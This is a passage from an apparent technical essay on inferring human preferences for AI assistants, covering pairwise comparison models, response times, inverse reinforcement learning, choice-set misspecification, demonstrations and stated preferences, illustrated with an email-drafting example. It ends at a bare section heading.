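For a single observer, Thurstone made the normal curve part of the scale's definition by spacing the specimens so that the observer's impressions would be normally distributed. He thought this could be checked, because a spacing worked out from the observer's varying impressions of one specimen should also make the impressions of the others normally distributed. If it does, the scale is consistent, but treating distances on it as measures of how much the person cares requires a further assumption.

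A badly wrong error distribution can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose that on 62 per cent of days the warm draft is better for the user by 0.2, and on the other 38 per cent, when the recipient is formal, the plain draft is better by 1.0. On average, the plain draft is better by about a quarter of a point (0.62 × 0.2 − 0.38 × 1.0 = −0.26). A Bradley–Terry fit to the clicks would put the warm draft ahead by half a point.

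### Anchoring the scale

One remedy is to ask about single responses as well as pairs. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model each response's reward as normally distributed, with its own average r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, since doubling every r and every s leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They prove that two yes-or-no questions about each response are enough, if each question asks whether the response's reward is above a different fixed threshold.

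For the email user, the low threshold might be "Would you send this?" and the high one "Is this better than what you would have written?" Place them at −1 and +1, which sets the zero point and the unit of the scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers. Then

s = (high threshold − low threshold) ÷ (z₁ − z₂)

r = low threshold + s × z₁

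The answers about the short warm draft now separate users whose comparisons look the same.

| User | r | s | "Yes" to low threshold | "Yes" to high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 93% | 31% |
| More consistent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 16% |
| Cares twice as much | 1.0 | 1 | 98% | 50% |

The more consistent user and the user who cares twice as much would make identical pairwise choices. But compared with the original user, the more consistent user says less often that the draft beats their own writing, and the user who cares twice as much says so more often.

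This works only if the questions mean the same thing to everyone. If the user who cares twice as much also has thresholds twice as far from zero, at −2 and +2, their answers will be 99.9 and 16 per cent, the same as the consistent user's. Anchors are therefore more convincing for tracking one person over time than for comparing two people, provided the one person's standards don't change. Fang and colleagues instead use anchors to represent disagreement among annotators, and take their threshold labels from other reward models and AI judges.

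### Response times

People often decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them, and they usually reach it sooner when the difference in utility is larger. The time a user takes to click could therefore help show how strong their preference is, which the click alone does not reveal.

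*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives a condition on response times under which choices reveal which option has the higher average utility, whatever the distribution of the errors. Suppose the user always answers faster when the gap in utility on that occasion is bigger. The number of times the user picks the warm draft within two seconds is then the number of occasions on which its utility exceeded the plain draft's by more than a certain amount. If the user has picked the warm draft at least as often as the plain one within every possible time limit, large leads are at least as common for the warm draft as for the plain one, however large the lead, so the warm draft's average utility must be at least as high.

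The user with formal recipients fails this test. They choose the plain draft quickly, because the gap on those days is large, but take longer when they choose the warm one. The only choices they make within a short deadline are for the plain draft, so the analyst can't conclude from the 62 per cent that warm is better.

Under the stronger assumption that errors are symmetric, favouring either option equally, response times can reveal preferences between pairs the person has never seen together. If the errors also have the same distribution for every pair, response times can predict how often the person will choose each option. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports "remarkable prediction accuracy".

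*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to models with parameters, again without assuming a distribution for the errors. In an experiment on choices between payoffs at different times, adding response times gave accurate predictions and changed the estimates of economically important parameters. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) studies a single decision maker. In one of its models, response times follow a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) that depends on the difference in value between the options and on how quickly that person usually answers.

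Response times in an email assistant depend partly on reading time, since a user needs longer to read two 200-word drafts than two 100-word ones, however strongly they prefer one. ResponseRank deals with this by comparing response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one person, one session or texts of similar complexity. Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison at the bottom with a reward gap of zero, meaning that its two options have equal reward. It then fits rewards so that faster choices tend to have larger gaps and all the gaps favour the option the person chose. The method uses only the order of the times, so a very long pause has the same effect as any other slowest time. When a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

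In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed that the gain depended on the response times by shuffling them. But the times came from formulas that made people respond faster when they cared more, so the result shows how much less data an assistant could need if its user behaves that way. Interruptions can also lengthen a real user's response times.

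### Red buses and blue buses

Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Sen's dinner guest violated it out of politeness. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that it also fails simply because some options are nearly the same.

In the standard example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter will presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But the logit keeps the odds of car to red bus at one to one. Since the two buses are equally good, it predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time.

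Near-duplicate options like the blue bus are common in text, because almost any sentence has close paraphrases. Suppose the email assistant offers one plain draft and three almost identical warm ones. The user wants a warm draft 62 per cent of the time, as before, and then picks among the three at random. Each warm draft gets about 21 per cent of the choices and the plain one gets 38 per cent. A logit fitted to these choices scores the plain draft 0.6 higher than each warm one, although a logit fitted to the same user's pairwise choices scores the warm draft 0.5 higher than the plain one.

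Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *RLHF and IIA* with answers to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4's answers were more informative and GPT-3.5's more concise, and a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. The fitted reward was correctly higher for GPT-4's answers when each query contained one answer from each model, but it was higher for GPT-3.5's when each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

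Xu and colleagues conclude that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual procedure, where developers fit a reward to pairwise comparisons and then train a model to maximise it. A pair has no third option that could change the odds between the two. Problems arise when someone uses rewards learned from pairs to predict choices among three or more options.

Similarity can still distort pairwise data by changing the size of the errors. McFadden describes a model in which the weights vary. The user cares more about warmth on some days than on others, which adds noise to a choice between a warm and a plain draft, but not to a choice between two warm ones, because the taste for warmth cancels out. Suppose the weight on warmth has a standard deviation of 1 around its average of 1.0, and the remaining errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between two drafts. The long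 warm draft then beats the short plain one 64 per cent of the time, and it beats the short warm one 31 per cent of the time. An analyst who treats the errors as equal in both pairs will conclude that the user accepts about 170 extra words for warmth, when the average weights imply 200.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up across comparisons, and pairwise data can test this. The email user's log-odds are 0.5 for choosing the short warm draft over the long warm one, and 0.5 for choosing the long warm draft over the short plain one. The model therefore predicts log-odds of 1.0 for choosing the short warm draft over the short plain one, which means that the user would pick the short warm draft 73 per cent of the time.

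Suppose the user in fact picks it 90 per cent of the time, because coldness is easy to notice when two drafts are the same length. Then no set of rewards fits all three percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data.

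The estimate therefore depends on which pairs the assistant happens to show. For this user, with unlimited data, the results are:

| How often the pairs appear | Fitted share, short warm over short plain (true 90%) | Fitted share, each other pair (true 62%) | Fitted gap, short warm minus short plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 83% | 69% | 1.6 |
| Short warm against short plain ten times as often as each other pair | 89% | 74% | 2.1 |
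| Each other pair ten times as often as short warm against short plain | 75% | 63% | 1.1 |

The user behaves identically in all three rows, but the largest fitted gap is nearly twice the smallest. An analyst who must use a false model can at least collect the kinds of pairs the assistant will later have to choose between.

A good fit also doesn't show that anyone compared the options. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically if someone builds a dataset by drawing winners from one source and losers independently from another. An option's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is among the winners than among the losers. A developer who labels every answer from a strong model as better than every answer from a weak one produces data of this kind without anyone comparing the answers.

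Some patterns of choice rule out random utility, whatever the errors. A user who ranks three drafts on each occasion can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the percentages for these three choices cannot add up to more than 200. If a user makes each of them 70 per cent of the time, they add up to 210. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate real cycles from noise. In two datasets, they found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity were real, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

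### Comparing sequences of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of behaviour, which required a rule for the reward of a whole clip. The usual assumption is that people compare returns, the sums of the rewards at each step. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the difference between the two sums, although different step-by-step rewards can have the same sum.

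People may judge clips by something other than return. Suppose a passenger wants to get home and each minute of driving scores −1. In the first clip, the car starts twenty minutes from home and drives towards it for a minute. In the second, it starts three minutes from home and drives the wrong way for a minute. Both clips have a return of −1, so the return model predicts an even split, but most passengers would surely prefer the driving in the first clip.

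W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. Heading home has zero regret, because the one minute driven and the nineteen remaining add up to the twenty the car needed at the start. Turning the wrong way has a regret of two, because the car uses one minute and still needs four, when it could have got home in three. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that the passenger picks the clip of the car heading home 88 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than return did.

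An analyst who assumes the passenger is judging return, when the passenger is actually judging regret, needs another explanation for the 88 per cent and may conclude that the passenger likes the roads twenty minutes from home. Asking "Which car drove better?" invites a judgement of regret, but "Which ride would you rather have had?" might get a different answer, because the badly driven car still ends up much closer to home.

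Both models also assume that the person can combine all their objectives into a single total. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two sequences are equally good, or incomparable because, say, one is faster and the other safer. Their model gives each objective its own utility and makes "incomparable" more likely the more strongly the objectives favour different sequences. For example, in a setting where two drives are identical, "equally good" might be the most common answer, at 35 per cent. If one drive is instead two points better on speed and two points worse on safety, the probability of "incomparable" can rise to 82 per cent. If the person had to pick one drive, they would be equally likely to pick either in both cases.

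The extra answer makes estimation harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small differences has a convex loss function. A search for the best fit can therefore get stuck on a worse one. They also assume that the analyst knows how many objectives the person has, which is reasonable for speed and safety in a car but harder to defend for everything a person might want from an email.

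## Modelling demonstrations

A driver's demonstration shows the analyst only the route taken, whereas a passenger's comparison of two drives includes both options. The analyst therefore has to work out what else the driver could have done and where the driver expected each turn to lead. Analysts usually do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan.

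### Actions and what they lead to

The standard set-up has states and actions. A state is the person's situation, such as waiting at a particular junction, and an action is something they can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

The value of an action includes its consequences. Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) the probability that it leads to state s′, and V(s′) the value of being in s′. Then

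Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the simplest version, V(s′) is the Q of the best action available in s′, so on a short journey the analyst can start at the destination and work backwards.

Suppose a commuter can turn left down a slow, ugly street (−1) to reach the river road (+2), or turn right towards the motorway (0 overall). With γ = 1, Q is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. Given these values, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the commuter turns left 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who considered only the first street would wrongly conclude that the commuter likes ugly streets.

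The probabilities p should be the commuter's own beliefs. If the commuter thinks the river road floods one morning in four, and a flooded road is worth −2, the river road is worth 1 on average. Q for turning left falls to 0, so the commuter turns left only half the time. An analyst who knows that the road never floods, and assumes the commuter knows it too, will underestimate how much the commuter likes the river.

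The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the actions in a demonstration to get its likelihood. If the commuter turns left on four mornings and right on the fifth, the likelihood is 0.73⁴ × 0.27, or about 0.077. A second reward function that makes the two turns equally good gives 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. An analyst who began with equal confidence in the two reward functions would now be about 71 per cent confident in the first.

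### Bayesian and maximum-entropy versions

Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives every route a reward of zero. Ng and Russell first proposed choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that requiring a fixed margin makes little sense, because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the analyst's list of features always misses something the person cared about (recounted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

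Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The analyst applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann likelihood and samples reward functions from the posterior distribution. This is useful when there are only a few demonstrations from one person, because the samples show the range of reward functions that are still plausible.

In Ziebart's version, the analyst lists some features and measures the average amount of each in the person's behaviour. The analyst then picks the most random (highest-entropy) policy that would produce the same averages, because this choice adds the fewest assumptions to the data. The result is a Boltzmann policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features.

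To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, works out the policy that follows from it, and computes that policy's average features. It then raises the weight on any feature the person's behaviour has more of than the policy's, lowers the weight on any it has less of, and repeats until the averages match. Rawat and Rust show that these weights are also the maximum likelihood estimate.

The email user gives a one-step example. When they can write any of the four drafts, 73 per cent of their emails are warm and 38 per cent are long. Each combination of warmth and length occurs once among the four, so the log-odds of a warm email equal the warmth weight, and the log-odds of a long one equal the weight on a hundred words:

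w = log(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 1.0

l = log(0.38 ÷ 0.62) = −0.5

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the held-out paths. Google has since fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Both projects pooled data from many drivers, whereas one commuter makes a few hundred trips a year, mostly repeats of the same trip.

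### Bus engines and dynamic discrete choice

Economists had derived the same equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust studied the decisions of one man, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. For each bus in each period, Zurcher either replaced the engine, which was expensive, or kept it and accepted rising running costs. Replacing an engine makes sense only because of its effect on later costs, so Rust used a dynamic discrete choice model, in which the person choosing takes future consequences into account.

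Rust could see each bus's mileage, but not everything Zurcher knew about it, such as an odd noise from the engine. He therefore gave each action's reward a random part ε, drawn from the extreme-value distribution behind the logit. With errors of unit scale and zero mean, the choice probabilities are

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

and the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

where both sums run over all the actions available in s. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has exactly these equations when its entropy term has a weight of one. The two models therefore predict the same behaviour, and no record of states and actions can tell them apart.

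They explain the behaviour differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher always takes the best action and the analyst is missing some of his reasons. In the other, the person's own policy is random. An assistant that sees its user send a plain email once a week can't tell from the emails whether these are lapses or replies to people who dislike warmth. In the first case it should write warmly every time, but in the second it should find out who those people are.

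Ramachandran and Amir's version differs from both because it values a future state by its best action alone. Suppose a left turn leads to the river road and a right turn leads to a second junction, where the commuter can take the motorway or the ring road. All three routes have a reward of 0. In their version, left and right are both worth 0, so the commuter takes the river road half the time. In Rust's version, the second junction is worth log 2, or 0.69, because the commuter can pick whichever road looks better that morning, so the commuter takes the river road only a third of the time.

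So if a commuter takes the river road half the time, one analyst concludes that they like it exactly as much as the other routes, and another that they like it 0.69 more. Rust's version is more convincing if the commuter checks the traffic at the second junction. But if the motorway and the ring road run side by side and jam at the same time, Rust's version repeats the red bus/blue bus mistake.

### What a demonstration can show that a comparison cannot

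A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among a thousand possible emails can carry almost ten. The person who writes an email also searches through the possible emails themselves.

Demonstrations sometimes reveal things nobody would have thought to ask about. Suppose the user ends emails to their sister with "Yours in custard", a joke left over from a school dinner. One old email is enough to reveal this, but an assistant could show the user pairs of drafts for years without learning it, because neither draft would ever contain the phrase.

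The analyst still has to notice the joke, because a program that tracks only warmth and length would miss it. Later methods use neural networks to learn the features along with the reward, and a language model reading the email might well notice an odd sign-off. But neither can learn from one email how much the joke matters, or that the user would be mortified to see it in a letter to the bank. In a teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information, though they were less affected when teacher and learner did not perceive the same things.

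A demonstration also can show which of two features a person cares about only if they could have had one without the other. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to recover how simulated travellers weighed different values when choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made this harder. If the shortest road is usually also the most economical, a traveller who takes it might care about either.

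### The email the user cannot write

All of these methods require information about what else the person could have done. Suppose the email user has the same values as before but can't write a warm email in a hundred words. The short warm draft, which used to account for 46 per cent of their emails, is no longer an option. The other three keep the same odds relative to each other, so the user writes the long warm one 51 per cent of the time, the short plain one 31 per cent and the long plain one 19 per cent (rounded).

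An analyst who doesn't know about this difficulty fits the model to all four drafts. Now 50.65 per cent of the emails are warm and 69.28 per cent are long, so the estimates are

w = log(0.5065 ÷ 0.4935) = 0.03

l = log(0.6928 ÷ 0.3072) = +0.81

The true weights are 1.0 and −0.5. The user seems to like long emails and hardly care about warmth, but they write at length because they can't be warm any other way. An assistant with these estimates would pad every draft. It would score a warm email of 400 words at about +3.3, when its true reward is −1.0. It would also pass over the short warm email, which it could easily have written and the user would like best.

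The fit does contain a warning:

| Draft | What the user writes | What the fitted weights predict |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, short | 0% | 16% |
| Warm, long | 51% | 35% |
| Plain, short | 31% | 15% |
| Plain, long | 19% | 34% |

If the fitted weights were right, the user would write the short warm email about one time in six. The chance of not seeing it in 18 emails would be under 5 per cent, so an analyst who checks the predictions against the emails should soon suspect that the weights are wrong.

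The analyst may suspect a problem without knowing what it is. If they assume that the user can't write the fourth draft and remove it from the choice set, the log-odds among the other three give exactly 1.0 and −0.5. They could also keep all four drafts and add a strong dislike of emails that are both short and warm. This fits just as well, because someone who can't write short warm emails and someone who hates them send the same emails. To tell them apart, the assistant can write a short warm draft and offer it beside a long warm one. This user, who simply can't write the short one, will pick it 62 per cent of the time.

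Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error with simulated people walking through grids with patches of lava. One example has the same reversal as the emails. The robot assumed that the person could have taken shorter paths with just as much lava, and inferred that they liked taking a long time, when they wanted to be quick.

The worst errors came when the robot's list included better paths that the person could not take and left out the worse ones they had rejected. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the list, and in one such case the robot inferred that they liked both lava and delay. The average loss from this type of error was about nine times as large as when the list only included too many paths. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot often still ended up with the same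 plan.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too large a choice set rather than too small a one. Including an option the person didn't have does little harm on average if their favourite was available. But the choice sets in the study were mostly drawn at random, and people's limits aren't random. For example, the email user's missing draft is the one they would most like to send. A large set is still a reasonable starting point, provided the analyst then looks for options that the fitted model predicts but the person never takes.

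### Copying the behaviour instead

An assistant could imitate the user instead of estimating rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that for imitation it doesn't matter whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. A perfect imitator of the email user would never pad a draft to 400 words, but it would also never write a short, warm one.

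Imitation can fail outright when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained to match the demonstrations could no longer walk. Another method was designed to separate the reward from the way the robot's body moves, and a robot trained on that reward learned to crawl.

### Skill, effort and habit

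The rambling user lacks a skill, and a difference in skill may also explain a finding from motor racing. Agents trained only to minimise lap time matched human drivers' speed, but handled the car in fundamentally different ways. Rawat and Rust take this as a sign that a hand-written reward leaves out trade-offs that people make without spelling them out. Another possibility is that human drivers can't handle the car the way the agents do, in which case their steering is weaker evidence of what they value.

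In professional tennis, the reward is more or less known, since a server wants to win the game. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this to infer players' beliefs from the direction of their serves. They concluded that the players' suboptimal choices came from distorted beliefs about how serving left or right affects their chances of winning. If they had assumed correct beliefs and estimated the reward instead, they might have concluded that the players preferred one side of the court.

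Effort is easier to put into the model. Suppose the email user dislikes each extra hundred words by 0.5, and dislikes typing them by another 0.3. An analyst who estimates the length weight from the user's own emails will get −0.8 and conclude that they would accept 125 extra words for warmth. When the assistant does the typing, they would actually accept 200. The analyst can estimate the effect of typing by comparing the emails the user writes with the drafts they choose, since only the former require the user to type.

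Habit is harder to separate from taste, because both would lead the commuter to do tomorrow what they did today. An interruption helps to tell them apart. If the river road closes for a month and the commuter goes back to it the day it reopens, they probably like it. If they stay on the motorway, either they found that they prefer it or they had been taking the river road out of habit.

### Demonstrations made to teach

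So far the person has been acting as if unobserved, but someone who knows that the assistant is watching may behave differently to help it understand them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game in which the person and the robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. They prove that doing the task as well as possible is not, in general, the best way to teach it to the robot.

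In their example, a person makes two items of office stationery and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If only the person's own items counted, their best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then learn only that θ is above a half, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that they are close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

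People do something like this without instruction. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had sixty people move across a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some losing them points. Half were only doing the task. The others knew that another person would watch their path and use it to cross a different grid. This second group took detours through several safe colours and looped around on them, which wasted time but made it obvious which colours were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the tiles' rewards better from these paths than from the efficient ones.

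An analyst who knows that a person is teaching can infer more from what that person avoids. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a person who walks on the pavement beside some grass. If the grass is fine to walk on, someone who is just walking uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show that it is fine. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person on the pavement. The analyst should now think it two-thirds likely that the grass is off limits if the person is just walking, and certain if the person is teaching. An analyst who mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher will therefore be too confident that the grass is off limits.

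Milli and Dragan prove that reading a teacher literally is never worse than reading an ordinary person as a teacher. Teaching is by definition at least as good for a literal reader as ordinary behaviour is. The literal reading is also by definition the best one for ordinary behaviour, so reading that behaviour as teaching cannot be better.

They then tested both readings on people's paths across the coloured tiles. The literal reading did slightly better even for the people who had been asked to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone doing the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests this may be because teaching a robot optimally requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

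A more accurate model of the person doesn't always help. In a version of Milli and Dragan's counterexample, three users like warmth, of whom two write gushing emails and one writes a polite email. Another six are indifferent to warmth, of whom four write curt emails and two write polite ones. An accurate model therefore has each group writing politely a third of the time, so an analyst who wrongly assumes the groups are equally common can't tell from a polite email which group its writer belongs to. A less accurate model, in which the indifferent group writes politely two-thirds of the time, gives the correct odds of two to one that a polite writer is indifferent, because its error offsets the analyst's.

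For an email assistant, the sent folder is mostly ordinary behaviour, while a sample that the user pastes into the settings with the words "write like this" is teaching. The user may have picked their friendliest email or polished it first, so an assistant that reads the sample literally might overestimate how much warmth they want. It would be riskier to treat the sent folder as teaching, because the assistant would read meaning into everything the user happened to leave out.

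### Edits and unedited drafts

An edit can count as a comparison between the old draft and the new one, but Jeon and colleagues also describe a richer interpretation, taken from robotics. A person who pushes a robot's arm at one moment is choosing among all the pushes they could have given. The robot interprets the push by smoothly adjusting the rest of its movement to fit. If a user changes "Dear Dr Patel" to "Hi Anita", the assistant could likewise make the rest of the email less formal and count the whole revised email as what the user wanted. Engineers can define which arm movements are close to the original, but it is much less clear how much a new greeting should change the rest of an email.

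Users probably send most drafts with few or no changes, and an unedited draft is easy to mistake for an approved one. Suppose it takes 1.0 units of effort for the earlier user, who can write all four emails, to turn any draft into the short warm one. They edit when the gain exceeds that effort, with the usual Boltzmann noise.

| Assistant's draft | Gain from editing | Gain minus effort | How often the user edits |
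|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, long | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Plain, short | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Warm, long | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

An analyst who ignores the effort of shortening a draft, and has data on only the two long drafts, will read the last row as a preference for the long warm email over the short warm one. This gives a length weight of +0.5, and the first row then gives a warmth weight of 1.0. The user again appears to like long emails, this time because they didn't make the effort to shorten them.

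Data on the third draft solve the problem. The log-odds of editing are w − l − c for the long plain draft, w − c for the short plain one and −l − c for the long warm one, where c is the effort. Subtracting the second from the first gives l = −0.5, subtracting the third from the first gives w = 1.0, and c is then 1.0. This works only if every edit takes the same effort. But cutting a hundred words takes longer than adding a friendly greeting, so an assistant would do better to estimate effort from the size of the change or the time it took.

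### Old emails and activity logs

A developer can also turn a user's own texts into comparisons, as the method DITTO does, by treating each text as better than whatever the language model would have written. Pukdee and colleagues' result about winners and losers from separate sources applies here, so the fitted reward measures how much more common something is in the user's writing than in the model's. Suppose 73 per cent of the user's emails are warm and 90 per cent of the model's are. The estimated weight on warmth is then log(0.73 ÷ 0.27) − log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or −1.2, although the user's true weight is +1.0. The estimate is correct for adjusting that particular model, since it brings the share of warm emails down from 90 per cent to 73, but it has the wrong sign as a measure of what the user values.

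A person's archive changes once they use an assistant. If the assistant writes half of this year's emails and the user sends them with light edits, an analyst who learns from the sent folder next year will partly be learning the assistant's habits. The analyst can reduce this problem by keeping a record of who wrote what and giving more weight to text the user typed.

The choice-set problem is hardest with activity logs, because nobody produced them as examples of anything. Jeon and colleagues include an even less direct kind of evidence, the state in which a person leaves things. Shoes in a neat row by the door suggest that somebody cares about tidiness, because someone had to line them up. To interpret such a state, an analyst averages over all the ways the person could have brought it about. If the receipts in an inbox are all filed in their own folder, the user might sort them by hand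 each evening, which would show that they care a good deal. A filter that a colleague set up years ago could equally have filed them. A log of who moved each message, and when, would show which explanation is right.

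## Interpreting what people say they want

If an assistant can't tell from the logs who files the receipts, it could ask the user. A one-sentence reply can settle a question that months of activity data can't, but only if the user knows the answer and the assistant understands it. Psychologists have doubted for about fifty years that people know why they choose as they do. Understanding the reply is also harder than it seems, because an ordinary request leaves out most of the information needed to specify a reward function.

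### Four forms of statement

People can describe what they want in several ways. The email user's true weights are w = 1.0 for warmth and l = −0.5 for each hundred words, and each kind of description determines something different about them.

| Form | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | "Warmth 80, brevity 40" | The relative size of w and l, over some range of emails |
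| Written instruction | "Keep it short" | l is negative |
| Reason for a choice | "I picked it because it's friendlier" | w is positive |
| Willingness to pay | "I'd read 200 more words to get a warm one" | w ÷ −l = 2 |

A reason is most useful alongside the choice it explains. Suppose the user never errs and picks the long warm draft over the short plain one. That choice alone leaves half the plane of possible weights, including those of someone who dislikes warmth but loves long emails. If the user adds "because it's friendlier", the weight on warmth, w, must be positive, which leaves three-eighths of the plane. If they say "because it's friendlier, even though it's longer", the weight on length, l, must also be negative, which leaves an eighth. Writing the short warm email left a quarter.

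Importance ratings depend on the range of emails the user has in mind. If the emails range from 100 to 200 words, length makes a difference of 0.5 to this user and warmth 1.0, so warmth is twice as important. If they range from 100 to 600 words, length makes a difference of 2.5 and becomes more important than warmth, even though the user's preferences are the same.

People also tend to rate everything highly. In PRISM, the public dataset that Chen analyses, the average importance rating was 89 out of 100 for factual answers and 90 for helpful ones, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same rating. Chen therefore rescales each person's ratings around their own average, which keeps their relative priorities but discards how much they care overall.

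Economists usually ask how much money people would be willing to pay. If a user says they would pay up to 20p to make an email warm and up to 10p to cut a hundred words, their answers directly give an exchange rate, with the warmth worth twice as much as the cut. However, people may name larger sums when they won't actually have to pay.

### Turning "keep it short" into a reward

"Keep it short" tells us that l, the user's weight on length, is negative, but not how large w, the weight on warmth, is. Two users with l = −0.5 could both say it, one with w = 0.4 and the other with w = 1.0. Offered a long, warm draft and a short, plain one, the first user would prefer the short draft by 0.1 and the second would prefer the long one by 0.5. An assistant that treated "keep it short" as an order to minimise length would serve the second user badly.

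What a user asks for also depends on what they have just received. Suppose the assistant shows a draft and the user can ask for a change in length, ask for a change in warmth, or say nothing. If the draft is long and warm, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the user asks for a shorter one 55 per cent of the time. If the draft is long and plain, that falls to 31 per cent, because the user asks for a warmer one 51 per cent of the time. An assistant that always writes long, warm drafts will get many requests for shorter drafts and none for warmer ones, and if it only counts requests, it will conclude that this user doesn't care about warmth.

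Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) raise the same problem about silence in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* They analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave, and they warn that people probably leave out things they want but already get. Even so, 22 per cent asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers because most AI systems are already polite.

The assistant then has to work out what the person means. Nearly half of these participants (49 per cent) wanted truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. Even careful readers disagree about such statements: when a second person independently coded a tenth of the responses for the values they expressed, the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance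 and 1 is perfect.

Users also convey things they don't say. Someone who tells an assistant "I'm about to go into a meeting" probably wants a short answer. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants saw two replies side by side. In 196 of 290 cases (68 per cent), they chose the one that took account of what the request implied. The researchers had selected these pairs after an earlier experiment, so the figure doesn't show how often people would prefer such replies in general.

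How much a statement helps depends partly on the system that uses it. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) had language models choose among options such as flights and headphones, with and without a description of what the user wanted. With one selection method, the description improved a Llama model's choices on all four datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, the description made no clear difference in most tests.

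### Prompts against choices

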